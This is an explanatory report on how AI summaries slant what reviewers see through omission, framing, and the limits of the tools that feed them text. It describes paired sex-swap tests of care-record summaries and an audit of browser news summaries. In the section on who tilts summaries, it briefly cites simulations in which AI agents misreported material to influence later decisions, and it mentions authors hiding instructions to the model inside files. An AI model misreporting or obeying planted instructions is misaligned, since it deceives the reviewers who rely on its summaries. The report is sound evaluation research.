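# Detecting covert slant in AI summaries when reviewers lack time or the original evidence

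## How a summary can mislead without a false sentence

A large language model (LLM) is a computer system that predicts and writes text. An AI summary is a short text that an LLM produces from a longer *source*, such as a document, a transcript, a recording or a set of files. The *reviewer* reads the summary to judge or decide something. A summary with no mistakes can still push the reviewer towards one conclusion through what it leaves out, stresses or softens.

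Suppose a 40-page report on a proposal to merge two hospitals' emergency departments contains twenty findings of equal weight, ten for the merger and ten against. An LLM writes a one-page summary that accurately reports six of the findings for the merger and two of those against. A fact-checker who compared the summary with the report would find no false sentences. But someone who read only the summary would see three favourable findings for every unfavourable one, and would not know that the report's findings were evenly split.

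### Slant, error and fair selection

*Slant* is a systematic difference between summary and source that favours one conclusion, person or group. In the simplest case its size is the favourable share in the summary minus the favourable share in the source:

6/8 − 10/20 = 75% − 50% = 25 percentage points.

*Covert slant* is slant that a reader cannot detect from the summary alone, whether or not anyone intended it. The hospital summary is an example because readers cannot tell from it how many findings are missing. If it had ended by mentioning four further findings in favour and eight against, readers could have seen the slant. *Manipulation* is slant that someone introduces on purpose, such as when a manager tells the tool to play up the benefits. The resulting summary could be identical to one that nobody meant to slant.

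Factual error is separate from slant. If the report gives the saving as £2 million and the summary gives it as £5 million, the summary lacks *factual consistency*, which requires the source to support every statement in the summary. The hospital summary has full factual consistency but 25 points of slant. A summary could also have errors on both sides and no slant.

Leaving findings out is not a fault in itself. If a source has ten findings for and ten against, a summary that keeps four of each drops twelve of the twenty but has zero slant. This score assumes that all the findings matter equally. If eight of the ten objections were about signs in the car park, a summary with six findings for and two against might be fairer, and only someone who understands the decision can judge that. The measure also uses the source as its baseline, so a faithful summary of a one-sided report scores zero.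 Whether a summary should correct its source's bias is disputed.

The word "systematic" also matters, because a single summary can be lopsided by chance. A tool that picked eight of the twenty findings at random would take six or more from one side or the other about 17% of the time. One lopsided summary misleads its reader, but it is weak evidence that the tool itself is slanted. Stronger evidence would be the same lean across a hundred reports, or a lean that appears in a *paired test*, which compares summaries of two versions of a source that differ in one detail.

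### What the count does not catch

The 25 points come entirely from *omission*, which means leaving out something in the source that bears on the decision. A summary with four findings on each side can still be slanted by *framing*, which is wording or order that changes the impression given by the same facts. For example, "nine in ten patients would reach hospital within half an hour" and "one in ten would need longer" report the same finding. Order alone can change the impression if the benefits come first and the objections come last, because a hurried reader may not get to the end.

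A lost qualification is harder to classify. The report may predict a saving of £2 million a year if building work finishes on time, and the summary may give the saving without the condition. A strict checker would fail that sentence, but a lenient one would pass it because the figure appears in the report. Lojo's TechRepublic article *AI Document Summaries* gives a fictional example in which a vendor's proposal promises next-day support, but its appendix limits the promise to weekdays and excludes one region. A summary that mentions only the promise matches the main section but misinforms a buyer in the excluded region.

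Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, measured changes in framing and the effect of order. They had four LLMs summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews, and used another model to label every source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the source's in 21.86% of cases, mostly through a shift into or out of neutral rather than a reversal. The interviews shifted in both directions. In the reviews the most common change was from positive to neutral, which is closer to slant because it consistently disfavours the same side. In 5.94% of cases, the summary resembled the opening third of the source much more than the middle third. The models were small or already old (GPT-3.5, Llama 3, Phi-3), so the rates are out of date. The researchers also assumed,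 without testing it, that a change of tone changes what readers decide.

### Why checking each sentence misses omissions

A fact checker takes each sentence in the summary and looks for support in the source. In the hospital example, the checker would check the eight findings but miss the eight omitted objections, because no sentence in the summary mentions them. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, point out that the usual automatic metrics also miss omissions, because they mostly test whether the source supports what the model wrote.

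To find an omission, a reviewer has to start from the source and have some idea of what the summary should include. COVERAGE-TRACE automates part of this. It swaps one fact in the source for a plausible alternative ("nearly three quarters" of schools becomes "nearly two thirds") and measures how much this lowers the probability an LLM assigns to the unchanged summary. The probability should fall noticeably if the summary includes the fact and hardly change otherwise. Karkehabadi and colleagues tested the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, one with the fact and one without. The chance that it ranked a summary with the omission as more suspect than one without was 76.4% to 82.5%, depending on the model, compared with 64% for the best rival method and 50% for guessing. But the result fell to around 60% after they corrected for the effect of rewording alone, and a person still has to choose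 which fact to test.

*OmitEHR* (Lin and Welch, 2026) addresses the remaining problem of judging what matters, in summaries of medical records. Lin and Welch trained a detector on summaries that clinicians wrote before LLMs were common. It predicts which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would include and flags those missing from the AI summary. Two clinicians reviewed its output for 25 hospital admissions. The detector found an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary, counting every flag that at least one clinician confirmed, compared with 3.3 for a pipeline of LLM prompts. These results are evidence of omission in general, not slant, because nobody checked whether the missing items favored a particular conclusion. The detector also presumably misses what clinicians habitually overlook, since it learned what is important from their summaries.

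### Where content drops out

Before an LLM summarises a file, software converts the file into text, sometimes with images of the pages, and splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model can take in only so many tokens at once, a limit called its context window. If the file is too long, the software may cut off the end, summarise the file in parts and merge the results, or put the text in a search index and fetch passages that look relevant. The model then writes the summary token by token, based on the request, the material it received and the words it has already written. A finding can be lost at any of these stages, and if it is lost before it reaches the model, using a better model will not restore it.

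The toolmakers' own documentation confirms many of the early losses. According to Google's *Add or discover new sources for your notebook*, the research tool Gemini Notebook does not import footnotes or comments from Google files. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, a guide for software developers, the system takes only the first 1,000 rows of each sheet in a spreadsheet and adds a summary written by a model, so the final summary rests partly on an earlier one. It leaves out charts embedded in Word or PowerPoint files. Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude* states that in PDFs longer than 100 pages, Claude processes the text but not the charts and images. Lojo reports that, according to Google's documentation for developers, Google's system reads only the first sheet of a workbook. If most of the objections to the hospital merger were in footnotes or on a second sheet, a model could treat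 everything it received even-handedly and still produce the six-and-two page.

Summaries can also lose content because a document is too long, though 40 pages would rarely be enough to cause this. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, when a single document exceeds 110,000 tokens (roughly 170 pages), the model receives the first 110,000 and the rest goes into a search index. OpenAI acknowledges that this can work poorly for summaries of very large documents, and warns that the details may change. Google's cloud console discards whatever exceeds the token limit, according to *Document understanding*. Microsoft's *How reference and document lengths affect Copilot responses* warns that its assistant Copilot sometimes uses only the beginning of a document. For documents of more than 300 pages, Microsoft tells users to choose the "Detailed" summary if they want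 it to cover everything.

These rules can produce slant even though none of them favours a side, because writers tend to put the case for a proposal early in the main text and leave exclusions and reservations to notes and appendices. A rule that keeps the beginning of a document and drops the end will therefore cut more of the reservations than of the case for the proposal.

Even when a model receives the whole text, it can miss material because of where that material appears. Earlier LLMs often overlooked the middle of a long input. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this still holds by giving models 20 documents, one of which contained the answer to a question, and moving that document through five positions. In English, the smallest model's accuracy varied by 6.8 points between its best and worst positions. The gap was 2.1 points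 for OpenAI's far larger GPT-5.2, and models that reason at length before answering were almost unaffected. Strong models have therefore largely overcome this weakness when answering questions. The result may not carry over to summaries, because a model writing a summary has to decide what is important without a question to guide it.

*Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Olabisi and Agrawal in which tweets were sorted by dialect and the summary could favour whichever group came first. Parliamentary debates raise the same difficulty, because a model that neglects the middle of a transcript underrepresents the people who spoke then. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) treats such unequal inclusion as a measurable bias.

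### Who or what tilts the summary

The hospital summary could have come about in several ways. An LLM learns what belongs in a summary from its training data, so if that data emphasizes results over reservations, the LLM may too. The tool's design sets row limits, default lengths and cut-off points. The company that sells the tool could instruct the model to treat certain products or clients gently. The document's author can put the good news on page one and the rest in an appendix, or hide instructions to the model in the file. The model itself could also have caused the slant. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found AI agents misreporting material to influence later decisions, though in simulations, not real incidents.

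A reviewer cannot tell from the summary alone whether a design limit or an author's trick made it misleading, but the cause affects how to check for it. A design limit affects every file with the same structure, so a trial with a few documents whose contents the reviewer already knows should expose it. That trial will miss an author's trick if it is in some other file, and the trick may be in only one.

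### No time, or no source

Reviewers often lack time for the obvious defence, which is to read the source. At 500 words a page and 240 words a minute, the 40-page report takes nearly an hour and a half. Checking the citations for eight sentences takes a few minutes but cannot reveal the missing objections. The citations may also be uneven. According to Microsoft's *Create a summary of your document with Copilot in Word*, Copilot considers the whole document but does not always cite its later parts. A busy reviewer can still make a *spot check*, which compares a sample of summaries, or of omitted material, with the source. Ten minutes with a few randomly chosen pages of the hospital report would probably turn up findings that the summary lacks, most of them objections.

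Other reviewers cannot see the source at all. The recording may have been deleted, another office may hold the file, or the reviewer may lack permission to view it. More time does not help these reviewers, because they can only check the summary for internal consistency, and that check does not reveal covert slant.

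## Care records summarised twice with the person's sex changed

A social care record can run to decades of notes. A social worker who takes over a case, or a manager who decides how soon someone should visit, rarely has time to read it all. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics (LSE) used a paired test to check whether LLM summaries of such records differ between men and women with the same needs. Rickman started with a London local authority's notes about 617 older people, made a second version of each with the person's sex changed, and had four models summarise both versions. Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma were new in 2024. Meta's BART and Google's T5, much simpler models from 2019, served as benchmarks.

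Each model summarised each version at six length settings, which makes 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. LSE's press release, *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), reports 29,616 pairs, double the real number, and news reports repeated the error.

### Making the second version

The notes were "pen portraits", short descriptions of a person's needs that social workers write during an assessment. Rickman started with records of 3,046 people and kept the 2,030 portraits of at least 200 words. He then removed duplicates and portraits of more than 500 words (too long for his graphics card's memory). He also removed portraits that would not describe a comparable situation if the person's sex were changed, including any that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, for example in a history of mastectomy.

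Llama 3 then copied each portrait, correcting typing errors, and rewrote the corrected copy for the other sex. If Llama 3 had rewritten the original directly, the swapped version would have had fewer typing errors, which might have caused a difference between the summaries. In a typical pair, an 87-year-old Mrs Smith who "cannot mobilise independently at home in her one-bedroom flat" becomes a Mr Smith in his one-bedroom flat.

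Finally, a program compared the two versions and discarded any pair that differed in the number of sentences or in the number of words per sentence, ignoring gendered words and very common ones. Of the 617 pairs that passed, 361 were originally about women and 256 about men. Because the program only counted words, it would have missed a sentence in which Llama 3 had swapped one adjective for another. But Rickman reports that the words he later counted by theme appeared equally often in the male and female versions, which means few such changes can have affected those counts.

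### Comparing the summaries

Rickman compared the summaries in three ways, starting with tone, which he measured with two programs. SiEBERT labels each sentence positive or negative, and Regard, designed to detect bias against demographic groups, gives a score between 0 and 1. He had planned to use a third program, but first tested all three on the care records themselves. The third gave different scores to texts that were identical except for the person's sex, according to an appendix to the March 2025 working paper. He dropped it because it could have found slant in summaries written by an even-handed model.

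For the second comparison, he listed words on four themes: physical health, mental health, physical appearance and subjective language (such as "dirty" or "rude"). He counted how often each model used them for men and for women.

The third comparison took every word separately. With thousands of words, some will differ between the sexes by chance, so Rickman counted a word only if it passed two tests. One compared its total for men with its total for women, with a correction for the number of words tested. The other was a regression that compared the two versions of the same record at the same length setting:

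log(expected count) = constant + b × male + length setting + record.

Here "male" is 1 for summaries about men and 0 for summaries about women, so the word appears e^b times as often for men. For Gemma's use of "unable", b is 0.30, so "unable" appears about 35% more often for men (e^0.30 ≈ 1.35).

### Results for the four models

In the table, tone runs from 0 to 100, and a positive number means that the women's summaries were more positive.

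| Model | Tone gap, SiEBERT | Tone gap, Regard | Physical-health words, women / men | Mental-health words, women / men | Single words that differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | +4.20 | +0.69 | 14,391 / 15,065 | 3,351 / 3,623 | 34 |
| Llama 3 | −0.55 | −0.21 | 13,696 / 13,618 | 2,930 / 2,912 | 0 |
| BART | +0.94 | −0.36 | 6,735 / 6,734 | 1,608 / 1,704 | 21 |
| T5 | −1.00 | −0.49 | 5,568 / 5,640 | 1,426 / 1,379 | 2 |

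None of Llama 3's gaps is larger than chance would explain. T5's summaries were slightly more negative in tone for women, and the two programs gave conflicting results for BART. Gemma stands out on every measure. Because councils allocate care by need, a more positive tone can disadvantage women by making their needs seem less serious.

Gemma used 4.7% more physical-health words and 8.1% more mental-health words for men than for women. It wrote 3,702 summaries for each sex, so the physical-health gap amounts to one extra word in every five or six summaries. The words highlighted in headlines were rarer still. "Disabled" appeared 18 times for men and once for women, "complex" 167 times and 105 times, and "unable" 373 times and 276 times. For "unable", that is about 10 uses per 100 summaries of men and 7.5 per 100 summaries of women.

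The word "text" had by far the largest gap in absolute numbers, appearing 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men, because Gemma more often opened a woman's summary with a phrase like "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs" and a man's with a statement about the man. In a 50-token summary, such an opening takes space that could have gone to a diagnosis. One man's summary lists delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's version of the same record has only "subsequent health complications". "Able" was also more common for men (848 against 689), which suggests that Gemma generally described men more concretely, rather than simply presenting them as more helpless.

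The older models' summaries for men and women differed more in which facts they included. BART ended one woman's summary with a sentence about her "unwise decisions about her care needs" that the matching man's summary lacked. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men. That is too few uses for the difference to be statistically significant, though Rickman points out that a single such sentence could sway a care professional.

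### Mr Smith and Mrs Smith

The best-known pair comes from Gemma and concerns an 84-year-old who lives alone. ("Smith" is a stand-in for the real name.)

| Summary of the male version | Summary of the female version |
|---|---|
| Mr Smith has "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". | "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." |

A manager who saw both cases would probably send someone to Mr Smith first. But only one of these people exists, so the manager would see only one summary. The one about Mrs Smith is fluent, mentions her limitations, and may be accurate in every word. It may even report one of the same facts as the other summary, because an 84-year-old without a care package could be coping alone or going without help they need. Calling her "independent" implies the first, and the manager would not learn from the summary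 that the second was possible.

If the manager opened the record, they would presumably find the poor mobility there and see that the summary had omitted it. But every summary leaves something out, so the manager would have no reason to connect the omission with Mrs Smith's sex. Long experience with the tool would not help much either, because the men and women on a real caseload have different needs, and a reader would attribute differences between their summaries to the people themselves. Even with perfectly matched pairs, a standard sample-size calculation suggests that someone would need roughly 1,800 summaries for each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap in "unable".

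Rickman expects summaries to be most useful to people who do not know the case, such as managers allocating work and social workers with a new client. These readers are also the least able to notice that something is missing.

### What the pairs prove

The measure of slant in the hospital example depended on a judgement about how much each finding mattered. A paired test avoids that judgement. Nobody has to decide how much space Mrs Smith's mobility deserves, because whatever the right amount is, it should be the same for Mr Smith. Rickman takes this standard from a definition of fairness that Kusner and colleagues published in 2017. For a person with sex *a* and other characteristics *x*, a model is fair if, for every possible output *y*,

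P(output is *y* with sex left as *a*, given *a* and *x*) = P(output is *y* with sex changed to *a′*, given *a* and *x*).

The definition compares probabilities because an LLM's output is partly random, and the same model will usually summarise the same record differently on a second run. The two Smith summaries therefore don't prove on their own that sex made the difference, since two summaries of the female version might also have differed. Proving it for this one record would require summarising each version many times. Random variation should favour men about as often as women, so a lean that persists over thousands of summaries must come from the person's sex, the only thing that changed.

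Two further results support this conclusion. Llama 3's summaries of the same pairs showed no lean, so the procedure does not create one by itself. This control is slightly weakened because Llama 3 also wrote the swapped texts and may summarise its own prose more evenly. When Rickman repeated the test on about 400 invented case notes, Gemma's summaries again differed by sex and Llama 3's did not.

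When a diagnosis appears only in the man's summary, Gemma may have left it out of the woman's or added one that was not in the record. To check, Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found 18 diagnoses that were absent from the record, out of about 1.6 million opportunities to find one. Gemma therefore almost certainly omitted a recorded diagnosis from the woman's summary. The search does not settle the matter for words like "complex", which are judgements rather than diagnoses.

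Diagnoses are easier to test because they can be checked against an independent answer. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, for example, swapped the sex in 50 real patient notes and compared the diagnoses from OpenAI's GPT-4o with the patients' discharge diagnoses. Summaries have no such answer to check against, but a third version of the record with no sex stated could serve as a baseline. A model may still assume a sex, however, and *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) tests for this by giving models neutral cases and asking them to name the patient's sex.

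Rickman's study does not show that any woman received less care, because no social worker read the summaries and no care decision depended on them. Rickman argues that the tone and content of notes shape first impressions, and that it would be optimistic to expect a later visit to undo them completely. That is plausible, but testing it would take an experiment in which social workers receive one version or the other at random and decide how much care to offer.

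### What a swap cannot find

A paired test detects only slant that depends on the detail it changes. Rickman's pairs could not have revealed that a model understates the needs of people with poor English, or that it plays down complaints about the council. A paired test also misses anything left out of both summaries. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) reports such omissions in LLM summaries of life-story interviews with Americans. Psychology researchers had read eight of the interviews in full, so they noticed that the summaries of one consistently left out the death of the person's brother. Changing that person's sex might not have exposed the omission.

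Some swaps also produce records that could not exist. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of LLMs that help to prioritise emergency patients, left 22 cases unpaired because they involved pregnancy or conditions of the testicles, ovaries, prostate or cervix. Such exclusions keep the comparison valid, but they remove cases in which a person's sex may matter most. Rickman's results do not show how Gemma would summarise an older woman's account of a violent husband.

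Other swaps produce records that are possible but unusual. For example, one of BART's summaries mentions that Mr Smith has visitors from the army. Few women now in their eighties served in the army, so if a model summarised the female version differently, the cause might be the unusual combination and not sex alone. A partial check would be to analyse the 361 pairs that began as women's records separately from the 256 that began as men's, because the unusual combinations would be in the male versions of the first group and the female versions of the second.

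The short inputs are a further limit, since a reviewer could read a 500-word portrait in about two minutes and would hardly need a summary. Rickman sees no compelling reason why longer inputs would change the gendered language. They might well change the omissions, though, because a model condensing twenty years of notes has to leave out far more, and what it leaves out could differ more between men and women.

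### Swapping a name

The same method works for a bidder in a tender or a party to a dispute. Suppose a council uses an LLM to summarise bids for a payroll contract and wants to know whether the tool favours a large, well-known firm. The council makes two copies of the firm's bid, replacing the firm's name with a small competitor's in one and an invented name in the other. The name has to change everywhere, including email addresses, page headers and the list of past clients. The council runs the tool thirty times on each version and counts how many of the bid's eight weak points each summary mentions. If the average is three under the well-known name and five under each of the others, the tool is favouring the well-known firm.

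The name is invented because a real one carries information. A model may have learned from its training data that the large firm is reliable, and this may influence the summary. Some buyers might welcome that knowledge, but a reader who expects a summary of the bid would not know that it had influenced the text.

The main swap in *EQUITRIAGE* changes both the patient's sex and first name. Because first names can suggest race as well as sex, a second version changes the sex but keeps the name, so "Keisha, 59-year-old female" becomes "Keisha, 59-year-old male". A third version removes both. For a bidder, the equivalent would be to change the name but keep the address, in case the tool's output depends on the region rather than the firm.

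The simplest swap for two sides in a dispute is to exchange their names throughout the file and leave the claims where they are. This works for two little-known companies but badly for two political parties, because their policies identify them even after the names are exchanged.

### Google's reply and newer evidence

Google told reporters that its teams would examine the findings, according to Digital Health's *AI used by local authorities may introduce gender bias in care* (2025). Technology Magazine's *Gender Biases in Google's AI Compromise Healthcare, LSE Says* reports Google's objection that Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma, which was in its third by the time the company replied. The magazine also notes that Google never suggested Gemma for medical use. Google's objection is fair, since the result does not show how a later model behaves, but a newer version is not evidence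 of a fix either, and any council that wanted reassurance would have to repeat the test. The magazine also incorrectly reports that the study found bias in the systems that more than half of England's councils use. LSE stated that more than half of councils use LLMs to support social workers, but that it was unclear which models.

Newer tests do not settle the question for summaries. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* covers more recent commercial models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but examines the diagnoses they suggest. Subbiah and colleagues did study summaries, using three small open models from 2024. They left the 154 interviews unchanged and compared summaries made with and without a sentence in the prompt that correctly stated the speaker's race and gender. This avoids impossible records, though the interview may already reveal the speaker's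 race or gender. With the added sentence, all three models listed self-awareness or personal growth less often among the core values of Black men. Llama 3.1, a close successor to the Llama 3 model that passed Rickman's test, listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women. Many of the shifts were small, but they are a reason not to assume that Llama 3's clean result applies to its successors or to other kinds of text.

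Councils have adopted the tools quickly. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that found 85 local authorities using AI transcription in social care. These tools often write summaries too, and Parker's *Transcribing trust* (2025) warns that bias is harder to see in a summary than in a transcript. The institute also interviewed 39 social workers in 17 authorities. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that the institute called current approaches to evaluation "limited and light-touch". According to Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time*, the institute found that councils mostly measure efficiency, not the effect on people who receive care.

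Newcastle City Council's *Magic Notes*, a public record from December 2025, describes one such tool. Social workers record a conversation, an OpenAI model drafts the summary, and the social worker must check it against the transcript before copying it into the case file. The council lists the supplier's figure of 98% transcription accuracy, tested templates and these staff checks as safeguards against unfair outcomes. A careful social worker who was in the room may well notice a missing fact, but they see only one version of each conversation, so they cannot check, as a paired test would, whether the summary changes when the person's sex is changed.

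That test requires access to the sources. In Newcastle, the supplier deletes its recordings and transcripts within 120 days, after which a manager may have only the summary in the case file. The council could run the test before then, or keep a sample of transcripts to test later. It could also use Rickman's invented case notes, which he published with his code because he could not share the real records.

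## News and policy documents summarised by competing AI systems

Reviewers can compare how different AI systems summarise the same source, whereas a paired test changes one detail of the source and keeps the system the same. If three systems summarise the same newspaper article and only one makes the article's argument sound weaker, the article alone cannot be the reason.

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) compares the summary features built into three web browsers: Google's Chrome, which uses Gemini; Microsoft's Edge, which uses Copilot; and Comet, from the AI company Perplexity. The articles were political news from January 2024 to June 2025, taken from fifteen US outlets: five on the left (such as CNN), five in the centre (such as Reuters) and five on the right (such as Fox News). In February and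 March 2026, a program opened each article in each browser, requested the default summary and saved it. All three browsers produced a valid summary for 13,777 suitable articles, giving 41,331 summaries in total.

The browsers consistently refused to summarise two other outlets, Breitbart and ZeroHedge, so the results do not cover them. Chrome sometimes wrote a plausible summary when the page showed only a CAPTCHA, a test that asks visitors to prove they are human. A reader who had only the summary would have had no sign of the error. Xia and colleagues used screenshots to find 628 such summaries from Chrome and seven from each of the other browsers, and removed them all.

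### Accuracy

To measure accuracy, Xia and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 split each summary into sentences that made sense on their own and compare each one with the article. A sentence was "supported" if the article backed every fact in it, "contradicted" if the article conflicted with any of them, and "unverifiable" if the article neither confirmed nor ruled out some part of it. A summary's accuracy is the share of its sentences that were supported.

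On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%, and the other 14.7% were unverifiable. Edge was the most accurate (88.3%), followed by Comet (83.4%) and Chrome (76.6%). Summaries were about equally accurate for articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. GPT-5.5's labels matched human labels for 94% of 880 sampled sentences.

Most of the failures were minor. A human annotator found 163 faulty sentences in that sample and sorted them by type. The most common fault was misattribution, with 51 cases, often because the summary had merged two speakers, so that "A said X" and "B said Y" became "A and B said X and Y". Another 19 sentences failed only because they added correct background that the article lacked, and one failed because it corrected the article's own mistake. Only nine contained a made-up claim, but each was in a different summary.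 Since there were 90 summaries, a reviewer who relies on a single one has about a one in ten chance of reading something invented.

This score, like other checks of factual consistency, ignores omissions.

### Political bias and tone

Xia and colleagues therefore measured political bias separately. They had another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, label every article and every summary on the same three scales. The first rated the author's framing, tone and choice of words from −2 (far left) to 2 (far right). The other two rated the text as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (1), one towards Democrats and one towards Republicans. A summary counted as reducing bias if its label was closer to zero than the article's, and as introducing bias if the article was neutral and the summary was not.

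Averaged over the browsers, 28.3% of the 2,919 left-leaning articles and 33.3% of the 2,477 right-leaning ones received a less biased summary, while 94.7% of the 8,381 neutral articles received a neutral one. In an average browser, summaries reduced or removed the lean of about 1,650 articles and added a lean to about 440 neutral ones. This ratio of nearly four to one is smaller than the percentages suggest because neutral articles outnumber the others.

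The summaries also changed the emotional tone of articles, making some calmer and others more alarming. They toned down anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed it and added anger to only 2.3% of the others. For fear, the figures were 21.2% and 11.7%. Summaries usually added fear by dropping hedges and reassuring context, but sometimes they did so just by reordering events. One article first reported that a fire was under control and then explained how it had started. The summaries began with the fire breaking out, which made the same facts more frightening.

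Individual labels are less reliable than the totals. Two human annotators checked GPT-5.2's labels on 25 articles and their 75 summaries. GPT-5.2 matched the human label 80% of the time for ideology and 82% for stance towards Republicans. The task is also hard for people, since the two annotators agreed on ideology only 79% of the time.

### The gap between praise and criticism of Republicans

The browsers made 41.2% of the 835 pro-Republican articles more neutral, but only 22.6% of the 4,203 anti-Republican ones. The gap appeared in Edge (53% vs 24%), Chrome (40% vs 24%) and Comet (31% vs 20%). The rates for Democrats were nearly equal, at 34.9% of pro-Democratic articles and 33.3% of anti-Democratic ones.

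To explain the gap, Xia and colleagues read 20 articles and their 60 summaries. They found that praise often consists of warm wording, selective emphasis or one-sided quotation, which are easily lost when a text is shortened. Criticism is more often the substance of an article. A report on a senator's broken promises, for example, is hard to summarise without mentioning them. They also found that anti-Republican articles tend to focus solely on criticising Republicans, whereas criticism of Democrats is often a side theme in an article that praises Republicans, so a summary can easily omit it. They conclude that differences between the articles account for at least part of the gap.

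That is plausible, though it rests on five articles of each kind. But it cannot explain why Edge toned down so many more pro-Republican articles than Comet did, because both browsers summarised the same ones. In one case Xia and colleagues found, Comet reported an article's claim that it was misleading to blame Trump for something. Edge put this more mildly, writing that the article "discusses whether" Trump was responsible and argues that a criticism oversimplifies key facts. Edge usually introduces its summaries as "clear, concise", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" in 6.6% of its summaries of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of those of pro-Democratic articles. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that Edge may really be biased towards toning down pro-Republican content.

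Labelling errors could also account for part of the gap. Suppose GPT-5.2 wrongly labelled 2% of the roughly 8,700 neutral articles as pro-Republican and another 2% as anti-Republican. If it then labelled their summaries correctly, all 350 or so articles would seem to have become more neutral. The 175 in each group would be 21% of the pro-Republican articles but only 4% of the much larger anti-Republican group, so the figures would show a gap of 17 points even if no browser had changed anything.

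Comparing the totals instead of individual articles, as in the hospital example, avoids this problem. The table uses the label counts that Xia and colleagues published, and each share excludes neutral texts.

| | Articles | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Republican | 835 | 470 | 652 | 717 |
| Anti-Republican | 4,203 | 3,371 | 3,391 | 3,569 |
| Pro-Republican share | 16.6% | 12.2% | 16.1% | 16.7% |
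| Right-leaning | 2,477 | 1,292 | 2,133 | 2,469 |
| Left-leaning | 2,919 | 2,182 | 2,294 | 2,666 |
| Right-leaning share | 45.9% | 37.2% | 48.2% | 48.1% |

In Chrome's and Comet's summaries, the balance between praise and criticism of Republicans hardly moved, and the ideological balance shifted about two points to the right. Edge's summaries were more than four points less favourable to Republicans than the articles, and their ideological balance moved almost nine points to the left. So the gap between 41.2% and 22.6% is weak evidence that browsers in general slant their summaries, but the evidence that Edge does is fairly strong.

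Edge's users would have been unlikely to notice the slant. The full article was open in the same window, but people ask for a summary to avoid reading the article. Even someone who read both would have seen only one softened argument, which could be chance. Finding the pattern required thousands of comparisons between summaries and sources, and two other browsers to compare with Edge.

### Is a toned-down summary fairer or less faithful?

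A summary might describe a newspaper column as a discussion of a tax cut's likely effects when the column argues that the tax cut will ruin the state.

One view is that the summary is fairer than the column. Most readers want to know about the tax cut, and the columnist's angry wording tells them little about it. Xia and colleagues cite research finding that partisan news polarises its audience and that negative coverage drives people away from news altogether. On this view, a summary that keeps the facts and removes the anger helps its readers.

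The other view is that the summary misrepresents the column. Xia and colleagues also note that tone and emphasis show how important or urgent a journalist thinks something is, and can make the journalist's own bias easier to see. Toning down the language removes these signs but may leave the bias in place. If the columnist cites five studies, all unfavourable to the tax cut, a calm list of them is still one-sided. Readers are also more likely to mistake it for an impartial review of the evidence, so the summary has made the column's open slant covert.

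The same dispute arose during peer review of a revised version of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), Alessa and colleagues' paper on changes in tone. One reviewer objected that a slight shift in tone can be reasonable editorial judgement. Alessa and colleagues replied that they had chosen texts for which it is not, because a summary of a product review should keep the customer's verdict and every part of an interview is equally valid. The academic overseeing the peer review agreed about product reviews but not about interviews, because summarising would be pointless if every part mattered equally.

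The right standard depends on what the reader has to judge. Someone deciding how to vote on the tax cut may be better off with the neutral version, as long as it does not hide how one-sided the evidence is. But someone who must judge the text itself needs to know its stance. A regulator who reads only the toned-down summary might dismiss a complaint of bias that the original column would justify. An official who counts responses to a public consultation from such summaries could record an objection as a comment.

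Such reviewers need a summary that preserves the source's stance, but the summary does not have to share it. "The column argues that the tax cut will ruin the state and cites only studies that oppose it" is calm in tone and discloses both the column's stance and its one-sided evidence. Comet's sentence about Trump is similar because it attributes the claim to the article. Edge's sentence also attributes an argument to the article, but in a weaker form.

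The audit's ideology score may not distinguish well between these two kinds of neutrality. GPT-5.2's instructions were to disregard viewpoints that an author merely quotes or describes. A summary that reports a column's argument describes a viewpoint, so GPT-5.2 could label it neutral even though the argument is intact. Some of the measured reduction in ideological bias may therefore come from faithful attribution.

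When a tool tones down one side more than the other, its summaries are neither accurate nor even-handed. For example, it might report criticism of a proposal in full but soften praise of it, which would mislead a reviewer comparing submissions from both sides.

### How a changed tone affects readers

Xia and colleagues did not test whether the summaries changed anyone's mind. Alessa and colleagues did so in a later version of their study. Their measure of framing change is

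framing change = (1/n) × Σ 1[label of source *i* ≠ label of summary *i*],

where n is the number of summaries, the labels are positive, neutral and negative, and 1[…] is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. The 21.86% reported earlier is the mean of eight such rates (four older models on two kinds of text), which ran from 14.5% to 34.5%. The published paper by Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) gives an average of 26.42%, because it adds two newer models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3. Both changed the label of more than 40% of the interviews and about 27% of the reviews, so the newer models were not better at preserving tone.

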